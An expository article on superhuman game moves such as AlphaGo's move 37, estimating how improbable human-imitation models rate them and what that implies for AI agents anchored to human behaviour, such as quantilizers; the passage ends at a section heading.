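# Superhuman discoveries that models of human behaviour rate as nearly impossible

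## What it means for a model of human behaviour to call an action nearly impossible

Computer programs have found moves, opening strategies and algorithms that experts came to value and that almost no person would have chosen. In a few cases, researchers had also trained a model to predict what people do, and could use it to estimate how likely a person was to make the same choice as the program. The best-known case is move 37, which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A model of human play gave that move a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

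Such numbers matter outside games because some proposals for safe AI would keep an agent close to human behaviour. An agent kept close enough would presumably never play move 37, so these cases seem to measure what an agent loses under the restriction. How well they measure it depends on what a probability of "1 in 10,000" means in a model of human behaviour.

### From game records to probabilities

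A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation. A human-imitation model is a policy trained to predict what people do, from records of what they did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and online servers store many games move by move. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, describes a neural network trained on 30 million positions from one such server. The network receives a position s and returns a probability p(a|s) for every legal move a. For each training position, the program looks up the move a that the human made and shifts the network's weights in the direction that raises log p(a|s). Because the probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the human's move lowers the combined probability of the others. Repeated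 over the whole collection, this procedure maximizes the likelihood of the recorded moves, regardless of whether they helped win the game.

The finished network's first choice matched the human's move in 57.0% of positions held back from training. People do no better. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55% with an earlier network, and one of them, a strong amateur, scored 52%, give or take 6 points, when he tried the same task on a sample of positions. Accuracy is similar in chess, where Maia-3, trained on online blitz games, predicts 57.1% of human moves, a record when Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) published it in *Chessformer*.

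The model's output describes a population of players. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, interpret their network's output as a distribution over where an expert could place the next stone. The experts are the players whose games they used. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, point out that no single prediction per position can be right for all skill levels, because players of different strength play different moves. Maddison's group and Monroe's group therefore give their networks the player's rank or rating as an extra input. Even then, a probability of 1% could mean that every player makes the move one time in a hundred, or that one player in a hundred always makes it. The server that Silver's group used hosts mostly amateurs, so a low probability from their network is mainly evidence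 about amateurs and only indirectly about world champions.

An action's prior probability is the probability that a human-imitation model gives it before any search or evaluation. The action's surprise is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. An action with a prior of one half has a surprise of 0.7 nats, and one with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a surprise of 9.2. Base-2 logarithms give surprise in bits instead. One nat is 1.44 bits, so 9.2 nats is 13.3 bits, slightly more than the surprise of thirteen heads in a row. Because probabilities multiply along a sequence of actions, their surprises add. Maximizing the likelihood of the human moves in training is therefore the same as minimizing their average surprise. For the 5-million-parameter version of Maia-3, that average is 1.39, presumably in nats, which is the surprise of a pick from four equally likely moves.

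Measuring how good a choice is requires a different scale. In games this is usually Elo, a rating system in which the difference between two players' ratings predicts their expected score. Equal ratings predict an even match, and a 230-point gap corresponds to a 79% chance of winning, according to Silver and colleagues.

An anchored agent can depart only so far from a base distribution, which is a distribution over actions, usually derived from human behaviour. Designers limit the agent this way because the base distribution should contain few disasters. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on one such design, describes the base distribution as a set of outputs thought "normal" or "unlikely to lead to doom". An agent that instead maximizes a slightly wrong measure of success can pick an action that no person would take, where the error in the measure may cause the most harm.

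### Improbable compared with what

Any long sequence of actions is improbable, even if an observer would notice nothing odd in it. The networks of Clark and Storkey gave the expert's actual move an average probability of 0.11 on professional games and 0.13 on games from an online server. If those are geometric averages, the average surprise is 2.2 and 2.0 nats a move respectively; if they are arithmetic, it is higher. At about 2 nats a move, an ordinary game of 200 moves has a surprise of 400 nats, which is a probability of e⁻⁴⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁷⁴.

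Language models also give ordinary sentences very low probabilities. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell, 2022) lists some sentences with their log probabilities under a language model. The question "so what's going to happen?" has a log probability of −17.4, and a slightly longer remark about fisheries has −41.5. If the logarithms are natural, the question has a probability of 1 in 36 million, which is thousands of times lower than that of move 37, and the remark has a probability of roughly 1 in 10¹⁸.

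So surprise has to be compared with what is typical. For a single position, the natural benchmark is the model's entropy, which is the average surprise of the possible moves, weighted by the probabilities the model gives them. A move at 9.2 nats where 2 is typical stands out by about 7 nats, but a difference of that size is lost in the total for a whole game. Suppose, for illustration, that the surprise of each move varies independently with a standard deviation of 2 nats. The total over 200 moves then has a standard deviation of about 28 nats, so one such move can't be detected from the total. A very low probability for a whole game, program or proof is therefore no evidence that any step in it was unusual.

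How predictable human moves are also changes during a game. Clark and Storkey's accuracy rose during the opening, fell in the complicated middle game and rose again as the board filled up. For chess, *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) reports average surprise per move from simple models that use only the last few moves, and finds the same loss of certainty in the middle game, perhaps because more moves are viable there. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) found instead that human moves become more predictable as the game goes on. Their test set leaves out the first ten moves of each game, where players repeat known openings, so the findings need not conflict. Predictability also depends on the kind of move. Their model predicted 56% of all moves and 87% of pawn promotions. A surprise of 9.2 nats is therefore more unusual when a pawn is one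 step from promotion than in an open middle game with a dozen reasonable plans.

### One rare move and all the rare moves

A Go position offers about 250 legal moves. If nearly all of them have a probability of 1 in 10,000, together they hold close to 2.5% of the probability, and a faithful imitator would play almost four of them over a game of 150 moves. These figures are upper limits, because many legal moves in Go are absurd and presumably have far lower probabilities. Still, a person can be hundreds of times as likely to play some move of this class as to play one particular move in it.

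Expert Go players routinely choose moves that a model of human play rates as unlikely. The expert's move was among the ten that Maddison's network ranked highest in 94% of positions. The other 6% of expert moves, or about nine in a 150-move game, were spread over the couple of hundred that the network ranked lower. Clark and Storkey also saw experts choose moves outside their own network's top forty. These ranks do not show how often people play 1-in-10,000 moves, because a low-ranked move can still be fairly probable (a move ranked eleventh can have a probability of up to 1 in 11). In language the effect is larger, since speakers constantly produce sentences that nobody has produced before. LeBrun's group describe a heavy tail of sentences that are individually improbable but together account for much of the total probability.

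An imitator's chance of success depends on how many of the rare actions would work. Suppose exactly one move out of 250 wins, and the model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. An agent that samples moves from the model will find it about once in 10,000 tries. If twenty moves with that probability win, the agent needs only about 500 tries to find one. The probability of the move a machine chose is therefore only a lower bound on the chance that an imitator would have found something as good.

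### How far to trust the tail

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often people play the moves. For example, people should play about one in ten of the moves it rates at 10%. In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked this for the Maia model of 1900-rated players and for versions of it fitted to single players, and judged that the probabilities matched accuracy well for all of them. They checked only the move that each model ranked first in each position. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so the first-ranked move must have a probability of at least about 3%. The check therefore doesn't show whether people play moves rated at 1 in 10,000 that rarely.

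Testing priors this low would require pooling many moves with priors near one in 10,000 and counting how often people played them. If the priors are accurate, people should have played about a hundred in every million. Even a perfect match would only show that the priors are accurate on average, and the prior for one famous move in one position could still be off by a large factor. There is seldom direct evidence about the position itself. In the same study, only 0.02% of positions at the thirtieth half-move had occurred in the training data. For the rest, the model relies on similar positions, which may well be a poor guide in the positions where machines surprise people.

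The best evidence on the direction of such errors comes from research on language. The true probabilities of real sentences are unknown, so LeBrun and colleagues trained a model on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output as a language in which they could compute the true probability of every sentence. They then trained new models on a million sentences from that language and compared their estimates with the true probabilities of 500,000 others. The new models underestimated the probability of genuine sentences, by more the rarer the sentence was, and overestimated the probability of garbled ones. More training data reduced the error but did not eliminate it. The task was also relatively easy, because most of the new models shared the architecture of the model that had generated the language.

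If move-prediction networks err in the same direction as language models do, they give a sensible but unheard-of move too low a prior, and people are somewhat more likely to find it than that prior implies. Nobody has shown that they do, and the analogy is loose, because Go has a few hundred legal moves where language has endless sentences, and a network can learn from the rules which moves are legal. Predictions about strong players also call for caution for a reason specific to games. Monroe and colleagues separate the randomness in human play from what the model has failed to learn, and argue that the mix changes with skill. Bigger models hardly improve predictions for weak players, who are erratic but simple, but they help a good deal with strong players, who are more consistent and harder to model. A low prior on a deep move may then mean that strong players would not consider it, or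 that the network modelled the position too poorly to predict that they would.

### Suggesting and limiting

In AlphaGo, a model that imitates human players guides the choice of move but doesn't make it. The program chooses by Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly simulates continuations and spends more simulations on promising moves. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest sum of its estimated value so far and a bonus. The bonus is proportional to the move's prior, which is the probability the imitation model assigns to it, and shrinks each time the search tries the move. A low prior can delay a move but doesn't rule it out, because the prior has most influence early in the search. As simulations accumulate, the estimated values matter more, and the search, as Silver and colleagues put it, "asymptotically prefers actions with high action value".

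In an anchored agent, the model of human behaviour limits the agent's choices. A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction of its base distribution, and a KL-regularized agent incurs a penalty that grows with its divergence from that distribution. The human-imitation model therefore helps define the right answer. The restriction is just as strong when the agent has searched for a year and is certain that the best available action is one the model gives a probability of 1 in 10,000.

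One network can do either job, and the boundary between the two is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, ran tree search on top of human-imitation models of chess and Go and varied the constant that multiplies the bonus. A very large constant reproduces the imitation model, and a constant near zero gives an agent that takes the move with the highest estimated value. They wanted play that stayed human, so they also treated the prior as an "anchor policy", worth staying close to for its own sake. With 50 simulations a move and the constant at 2, search raised the 1900-rated Maia model's accuracy at predicting human moves from 53.2% to 54.3%. With the constant at 0.5, accuracy was 52.4%, lower than without search.

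The length of the search matters as much as the constant. In the formula, the bonus for an untried move is the constant times the move's prior times the square root of the number of simulations so far. For a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a constant of 2, the bonus is 0.0014 after 50 simulations, on a scale where a won game counts as 1. Almost any difference in estimated value outweighs that, so in a short search the low prior may in practice rule the move out. After a million simulations the bonus is 0.2, which is enough for the search to try the move unless its estimated value is much lower than that of the alternatives.

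## How AlphaGo came to play move 37, and how good the move was

AlphaGo played move 37 on 10 March 2016, in the second of its five games against Lee Sedol in Seoul. AlphaGo was playing Black, and Lee had just placed a white stone on the right side of the board, on the fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo placed its stone diagonally next to Lee's, on the fifth line, in a still largely open area.

Go players call this a shoulder hit. It keeps the opponent from expanding towards the centre, but it lets them push along underneath and take the territory between their stone and the edge. Players therefore usually play it against stones on the third line, where that territory is small, as AlphaGo did in game 4. Against a stone on the fourth line, the same move gives away more territory, and professionals had learned to regard that as too much.

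The move confused the watching experts. Michael Redmond, a commentator with the top professional rank of 9 dan, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it, apparently because he thought someone had relayed the move wrongly. Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 five months earlier, also found it odd at first. "It's not a human move. I've never seen a human play this move," he told *Wired*, in a passage reprinted in The Loop's *The sadness and beauty of watching Google’s AI play Go* (2016), and went on to call it beautiful. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes before he answered. An Younggil, an 8-dan professional, later described the shoulder hit as rare and intriguing and Lee's answer as exquisite. Lee resigned after 211 moves.

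### Where the figure of 1 in 10,000 comes from

The figure comes from DeepMind, the Google company that built AlphaGo. In a blog post after the match, Google wrote that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing move 37, "based on our data". Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, its current page about the program, repeats the number. Neither page names the model behind it or shows the model's output for the position. The natural candidate is AlphaGo's own human-imitation network, because the position had presumably never arisen before, so nobody could have counted how often people play the move there. In September 2016, DeepMind also released detailed commentaries by Fan Hui and two other professionals on the five games. The commentaries include the program's real-time assessments, according to American Go E-Journal's *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After “Exhaustive Analysis”*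 (2016).

The number is evidently rounded, since Google gave the same one for a move Lee played in game 4. It is also unclear which stage of the program DeepMind took it from. AlphaGo's search adjusts the imitation network's probabilities before using them, with a softmax temperature, a setting that makes a distribution sharper or flatter. Silver and colleagues list a temperature of 0.67 for the match against Fan Hui, and on the usual definition any value below 1 raises the probability of likely moves and lowers that of unlikely ones.

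The adjustment can be large. For example, if the raw network divides nearly all its probability equally among eight moves, a raw probability of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 330,000 in the search, and an adjusted probability of 1 in 10,000 corresponds to a raw one of about 1 in 1,000. Google described its figure as a human's chance of playing the move, which fits the raw output better. The probability of move 37 is still uncertain by at least a factor of ten, even if the network models people perfectly.

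### The networks and what each contributed

Silver's group describe the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui in October 2015. The program had improved a good deal by the time it played Lee, so their numbers are only a guide to game 2.

The first component, the human-imitation network, was trained on 160,000 online games between players ranked 6 to 9 dan on an amateur scale. In more than a third of those games, the weaker player started with extra stones. Training took three weeks on 50 graphics processors. The network AlphaGo used processes the board in a single orientation and matches the human move 55.4% of the time. The usually quoted accuracy of 57.0% comes from a larger, slower network that averages its predictions over the eight rotations and reflections of the board. Speed mattered more than accuracy in the search, and a version of AlphaGo using the slower network won only 5% of games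 against the standard version.

The second component is a policy improved by self-play. DeepMind copied the imitation network and had the copy play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, training made the winning side's moves more probable and the losing side's moves less probable. This took a day and 1.28 million games. Without any search, the new policy won more than 80% of its games against the original imitation network.

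The third is the value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had seen and 0.37 on games it had not seen. DeepMind then generated more than 30 million new games and took a single position from each, which reduced the error on unseen positions to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training set.

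The way those games were generated may matter for move 37. The imitation network played the first part of each game, the program then made one legal move completely at random, and the self-play policy finished the game. The position immediately after the random move went into the training set. The value network therefore learned from millions of positions in which the last move was one few people would have played, together with the result of strong play from there. This presumably helped it judge unusual moves more reliably than it would have after training on human games alone.

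The last component is a fast policy for rollouts, which are simulated games played to the end. It matches the human move only 24.2% of the time but takes 2 microseconds to choose a move, compared with 3 milliseconds for the imitation network. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one rollout. Both use a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to +1 (a certain win), so 0 is an even game and 0.5 is a 75% chance of winning.

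DeepMind ran a tournament at five seconds a move to measure how much each of these parts contributed. The full program on one machine had an Elo rating of 2,890. It fell to 2,416 without the value network and to 2,177 without rollouts. When DeepMind kept the search but replaced the imitation network with cruder probabilities based on local patterns, the rating was 2,077. The imitation network playing without search was rated 1,517. Its knowledge of human play therefore added about 800 points when used to guide the search, and the full program was nearly 1,400 points stronger than the network alone.

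One result of these tests is surprising. DeepMind could have guided the search with the self-play policy, which was much the stronger player, but the imitation network did the job better. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because "humans select a diverse beam of promising moves", whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one. That makes sense for a guide, since a search that starts out nearly certain of one move is slow to examine the others when the guide is wrong. It is their guess, though, and they report no experiment that tests it. For the value network the order was reversed, and training on the self-play policy's games gave better results than training on the imitation network's. So human records determined where AlphaGo looked first, and self-play had a large part in how it judged what it found there. (Its successor AlphaGo Zero did without human games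 altogether.)

### What an unlikely move needs in order to be played

In a position s, the search follows the move a with the largest sum of estimated value and bonus. In full, that sum is

Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here Q(s,a) is the average result of the simulations that have gone through the move, N(s,a) is the number of those simulations, and P(s,a) is the move's prior. The sum under the root counts the simulations through all moves b in the position. DeepMind set the constant c to 5 for the match against Fan Hui. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most simulations rather than the one with the highest average, because a few lucky results can inflate the average of a move that the search has hardly tried.

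After N simulations, an untried move with a prior of 1 in 10,000 has a bonus of 5 × 0.0001 × √N. In this example, nearly all the simulations have gone to a rival move with a prior of one half. Silver's group don't state what value an untried move starts with, but a common choice is 0, which represents an even game. With that value, the untried move gets its first simulation when its bonus exceeds the rival's value plus the rival's much smaller bonus.

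To be played, the unlikely move has to receive more simulations than its rival. When each has half of the N simulations, the unlikely move's bonus is almost zero, while the rival's is 5 × 0.5 × √N ÷ (N/2), or 5/√N. The unlikely move's average result must be better by at least this amount. The table converts these conditions into chances of winning.

| Simulations | Bonus of the untried move | It gets a first try if the rival's chance of winning is below | Lead in chance of winning it needs to draw level |
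|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 51% | 2.5 points |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 58% | 0.8 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 points |

A low prior can delay a move's discovery for a long time. If AlphaGo already has a good move with a 58% chance of winning, it runs about 100,000 simulations before it first tries the unlikely move. The unlikely move then needs about 100,000 more to catch up with the other move, which has received almost all the simulations so far. DeepMind partly allowed for this by making the match version extend its search if the most simulated move and the one with the highest average differ when time runs out.

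AlphaGo could probably have run a million simulations for one move against Lee. Rollouts ran at about 1,000 a second per processor thread on an empty board, so a single machine with 40 threads would have needed at least 25 seconds to complete a million. The distributed version that beat Fan Hui had 1,202 processors, and AlphaGo used about as much computing power against Lee. Each player had two hours per game. AlphaGo also kept the relevant part of its search from one turn to the next and continued searching while its opponent was thinking.

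AlphaGo's choice of move 37 despite a prior of 1 in 10,000 is evidence that it rated the move higher than the alternatives, but is little evidence of how much higher. Bailey (2017) argues in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move must have had a very high estimated value to overcome such a low prior. The last column of the table suggests otherwise. The move needs a clear lead in a short search, but after a million simulations a lead of a quarter of a percentage point is enough, provided the search tried the move early enough for it to catch up.

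Bailey also attributes the high value to the value network, reasoning that the rollout policy had learned only from human games. But a rollout starts from the position after move 37, so the rollout policy never has to choose the move. A policy that plays like a person from there can still win more often than after some other move, so the rollouts may well have given the move a high value too.

Her answer to the question in her title seems right, however. Even the finished program might have played something else. Rollouts involve random choices, the search picks a random rotation or reflection of the board each time it evaluates a position, and many simulations run in parallel and finish in no fixed order. If two moves were nearly equal in value, a second search of the same position could have ended differently. She adds that the search might never have tried move 37. It would have done so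 with unlimited time, but whether it would in a real game depends on how low the move's prior was. If the temperature setting had cut the prior to 1 in 330,000, the bonus after a million simulations would have been only 0.015. With a starting value of 0, the search would have tried the move by then only if the position was close to even or worse for AlphaGo.

### How KataGo rates the move

On its page, Google DeepMind calls move 37 "pivotal" and says it helped AlphaGo win the game. Participants described a more gradual defeat. American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol* (2016) reported that Lee told reporters afterwards he had never felt ahead, even at the very beginning. Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, said the program was confident of winning from about the middle of the game, well after move 37, when the professional commentators could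 not tell who was leading.

Later programs can be used to check the move more directly. KataGo is an open-source Go program, stronger than the AlphaGo of 2016, that learned mainly from self-play. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) presents KataGo's analysis of the game, and its assessment of the move is close to AlphaGo's. KataGo would have made one other exchange of moves first and then played the same shoulder hit.

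KataGo's main developer has since said that a recent KataGo network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. That is 2,500 times the probability from the model of human play, and it reduces the surprise from 9.2 nats to 1.4. The two probabilities measure different things, because KataGo's network has learned to predict what its own search will choose, not what people will play. Still, the 25% shows that a network with the right experience can suggest the move without searching.

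According to the developer, this is because the difficulty of move 37 has little to do with calculation. There are no critical tactics to solve, and a good player can easily see the likely continuations and the shapes they produce. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having 50 or 100 moves later, which he thinks no amount of brute-force search could settle. Professionals in 2016 didn't have the intuition that such an exchange could be good, though some may have acquired it since by practising with programs. He doesn't consider the move unique, because a top professional might find a comparable one that most strong amateurs would never consider.

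He also says that move 37 did not decide the game. Modern programs' evaluations hardly change through move 37 and the two or three moves after it. Lee's answer was fine, and both players had other options that were about as good.

The first of these observations is weaker evidence than it may seem. A program's evaluation of a position already assumes good play from both sides, so playing the best available move normally doesn't change the evaluation, even if it is the only good move on the board. The statement about the alternatives does make move 37 less remarkable, because if several were about as good, AlphaGo gained very little by choosing the one that people would almost never play.

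An anchored agent, which can't stray far from human behaviour, would then have lost almost nothing by being unable to play move 37, as long as the model of human play gave a reasonable probability to at least one of the alternatives. The developer doesn't say whether it did, and his account is an informal summary without figures for the individual moves. Moves that each gain almost nothing may still add up to a large advantage over a whole game. He describes programs as constantly suggesting moves that are very slightly better on average than what a professional would consider, and says it is unheard of for a person to beat them by better judgement of such long-term trades.

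### Lee Sedol's move 78

Lee lost the third game too, and with it the match. By the middle of the fourth game, on 13 March, commentators were again beginning to expect him to lose. With his 78th move he wedged a white stone between two black ones near the centre of the board. AlphaGo answered badly, its play got much worse a few moves later, and it resigned after move 180. This was Lee's only win of the match, and Fortune's *Striking Back Against the Machine* (2016) reported it the same day. Gu Li, another top professional, called the wedge a divine move and said he had not expected it.

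This is the other move that Google gave a 1 in 10,000 chance. According to a post in the forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*, a developer said during game 2 that DeepMind would use one version for the whole match, so the same network probably produced both numbers. A human therefore played a move that the model of human play rated no more likely than move 37.

This shouldn't be too surprising. Lee made more than 500 moves over the five games, so he had many chances to play a very unlikely one. He was also far stronger than the amateurs whose games had trained the network, at least in the version DeepMind described. For move 37, too, nobody has measured how likely he or another top professional would have been to find it.

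Whether the wedge was a good move depends on whether it is judged against AlphaGo's play or perfect play. Google's match report, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, quotes a professional commentator who called it brilliant and credited it with the win. Garlock (2016), in *Michael Redmond on AlphaGo, Lee Sedol and Honinbo Shuwa*, reported that by the next day Redmond had gone through the game carefully and was convinced that the wedge didn't work. According to a reply to apetresc (2016), *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo*, two professionals who commentated for the American Go Association could find no way to make it succeed if Black answered correctly. If they are right, the move gained nothing against perfect play. But Lee was already losing, so he risked little by playing it, and AlphaGo failed to answer it correctly.

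The low prior may have contributed to that failure. AlphaGo also uses the imitation network to predict its opponent's moves, so it spends few simulations on replies that people rarely make. Another post in *Sedol's wedge in game 4 against AlphaGo* recalls an interview in which Hassabis put the wedge's probability below 1 in 10,000, and concludes that AlphaGo would have had little earlier analysis to reuse when Lee played it. The settings for the Fan Hui match support this conclusion, because AlphaGo added a position to the search tree only after more than 40 simulations had reached it. By the formula, a reply with a prior of 1 in 10,000 and a value 0.01 below the best one gets about 50 simulations out of a million, and one that looks any worse probably stays below the threshold.

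This can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo could search again from the new position after the wedge was played. In tweets that us-patent.info reposted, Hassabis wrote that the mistake was move 79, AlphaGo's immediate reply. The value network still put AlphaGo's chance of winning at about 70% then, and the estimate didn't collapse until move 87. So for eight moves AlphaGo was searching from the actual position and still evaluating it wrongly.

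There are two plausible reasons. The refutation of move 79 may have depended on further white moves with very low priors, which the search again neglected until Lee had played them. Aja Huang, one of AlphaGo's main programmers, gave a similar explanation, saying that the policy network had failed to guide the search to the right continuation. Alternatively, the value network may have been wrong about a kind of position it had rarely encountered, and more simulations would have helped only if they reached positions it evaluated correctly. Hassabis's figures fit both explanations. According to KataGo's developer, modern programs are still weakest at precise calculation in sharp fights, where strong professionals occasionally out-calculate them.

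## What systems trained without human games play differently

AlphaGo's search initially favoured moves that a model of human play rated as likely, so a move like move 37 started at a disadvantage. In 2017, DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from games against itself. AlphaZero followed later that year and applied nearly the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The two programs show which human habits a strong player develops independently and which it can do without.

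### A policy that imitates its own search

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network. For a position s, the network returns a probability p(a) for every move a and a number v between −1 and +1 that predicts the result. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the training as a cycle. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, using almost the same search rule as AlphaGo but with the network's own p in place of the human prior. It then converts N(a), the number of simulations that went through each move, into a new set of probabilities:

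π(a) = N(a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(b)^(1/τ)

The program draws its move from this distribution. For the first 30 moves the temperature τ is 1, so a move that received 5% of the simulations has a 5% chance. After that τ is close to 0, and the program simply plays the move with the most simulations. The game ends with a result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce

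(z − v)² − Σ_a π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term makes v predict the winner more accurately, the second pulls p towards π, and the third keeps the weights small. If the new network wins more than 55% of 400 test games against the best one so far, it generates the games from then on, and the cycle repeats.

The second term trains the network to predict the moves chosen by the program's own search, just as a human-imitation model is trained to predict the moves of human players. The cycle works because the search plays much better than the network that guides it. In the final version of AlphaGo Zero, the network had an Elo rating of 3,055 alone and 5,185 with search. Each round of training transfers part of the search's advantage to the network, and the improved network then guides the next search. By the end, the network without search was nearly as strong as the complete version of AlphaGo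 that had beaten Fan Hui, which was rated 3,144.

Moves that humans rarely play start with a higher probability in these systems than they did in AlphaGo. An untrained network spreads its probability about evenly over the 361 points of the board and the option to pass, so every opening move gets about 1 in 362. That is 28 times the probability that the model of human play gave move 37. A move's probability can still fall during training. If the search never tries the move, its search probability π(a) is zero, and training lowers the network's probability p(a) further.

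So that such moves still get tried sometimes, AlphaGo Zero replaces a quarter of the network's probability with random noise at the start of each search in self-play. Most of the noise goes to a few moves at a time. The settings that Silver and colleagues give imply that, on a nearly empty board, the noise adds at least one percentage point to any given move's probability in about one search out of fifty. One percentage point is a hundredfold increase for a move rated at 1 in 10,000. If the move turns out well, the search returns to it, and even 16 simulations out of 1,600 are enough to train the network towards giving it a probability of 1%. Later searches can then find it without the noise.

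### The same design trained on human games

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. That result is little evidence of the effect of human data, because the two versions also had different network designs. Silver and colleagues estimate that a more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and that merging the separate policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

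"Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge" compares AlphaGo Zero with a second network of the same design trained on records of online amateur games. In positions from professional games, the human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. The human-trained player was also stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours of training and finished far ahead. The paper plots the ratings but gives no number for the final gap.

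AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 in online games, used the same network design and learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but started from human games. It was rated 327 points lower, at 4,858, and lost a match to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The difference can't be attributed to the human games alone, because Master also used hand-designed inputs and rollouts. Master also went on to learn from self-play, so the comparison tests the effect of starting from human play, not of staying close to it.

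AlphaGo Zero's network, trained without human games, picked the professional's move about half the time, only about five percentage points less often than a network trained on human games. A larger network trained for forty days without human games did so slightly more often (51.3%). AlphaGo Zero's network also predicted the winners of professional games more accurately than the network trained on human games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207, according to the AlphaGo Zero paper's table (one sentence in the paper's text reverses this).

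This experiment is good evidence that imitating amateurs limits a player's strength, but weaker evidence that the imitator falls short because it misses very improbable moves. When AlphaGo Zero disagrees with a professional, the accuracy figures are the same whether the human-trained network rates AlphaGo Zero's move at 20% or at 1 in 10,000. Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage must also come from evaluating positions more accurately, which helps it choose among ordinary moves.

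### Corner sequences in Go

Go games usually begin in the corners, where players follow standard sequences called joseki. Silver and colleagues recorded when AlphaGo Zero first played five sequences common among professionals, and which sequences it played most often at each stage of training. At ten hours the most frequent was a weak corner move, and at 47 hours it was the 3-3 invasion. Later AlphaGo Zero more often played a variation of that invasion that professionals had not known.

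The 3-3 invasion is a reply to a stone on the 4-4 point, the intersection on the fourth line from both nearby edges. The invader plays diagonally underneath the stone, on the 3-3 point, and takes the corner territory, while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the centre. Professionals often played the sequence, but mostly later in the game, when the wall would be worth less. They considered it premature in the first dozen or so moves.

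The early 3-3 invasion was known but out of favour, and only the later variation was new. A model of professional play from 2015 would presumably have given the invasion a low probability that early in the game. Once the invasion had begun, the model would have rated the next few moves as quite likely, because they followed the textbook sequence until AlphaGo Zero's variation departed from it.

Go programs have revived some old human ideas and confirmed some modern ones, but have rejected just as many of both, according to a reply in the forum thread *Some more group tax games! ("ancient" rules)*. AlphaGo Zero also learned things in a different order from people. Beginners learn about ladders, which are long forced chases across the board, very early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

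### AlphaZero's openings in chess

In chess, the early findings mostly showed agreement with human play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), the preprint that introduced AlphaZero, reports that the system discovered every opening that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database, and played each one frequently at some point in its training.

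*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) compared the program's development with five centuries of recorded games. At the start of training, AlphaZero's network rates all 20 of White's possible first moves equally, an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy was between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three runs, as much variety as an even choice among seven or eight moves.

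Human openings, by contrast, became more varied over time. In the 135 recorded games from before 1800, the entropy was 0.33 bits, because nearly everyone opened by advancing the king's pawn two squares (1.e4). By the end of the twentieth century, it had risen to 1.87 bits at the top level, equivalent to between three and four equally likely moves. AlphaZero's greater variety is partly an artefact of its training games, which include noise and random choices that leave some probability on every move.

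AlphaZero and human players arrived at much the same openings from very different starting points. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, AlphaZero's network came to favour 1.e4 and 1.d4, the two most popular human first moves. In the same period, the combined probability it gave to four standard replies to 1.e4 rose from 20% to 80%.

The Berlin Defence is the clearest case of a known but unfashionable choice. It is one of Black's answers to the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which White's bishop attacks a knight on the third move. Black traditionally replies with a pawn move, 3...a6, but in the Berlin, Black brings out the other knight. Experts long thought this slightly worse, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, showed in top-level play that it was sound. It has since become very popular.

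AlphaZero came to favour the Berlin Defence soon after learning the basics of chess, but only in some training runs. McGrath and colleagues trained it four times, changing only the random seed. Two networks gave the Berlin probabilities of 92.8% and 88.9%. The other two gave it 5.5% and 7.7%, and gave the traditional pawn move a higher probability. The researchers see no major theoretical difference between the replies, so chance early in training seems to have determined which one each network favoured. Human communities may well settle on one of two equally good moves in the same way. A move can therefore be improbable under a policy, human or machine, without being much better or worse than the usual choice.

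### Sacrifices and rook's pawns

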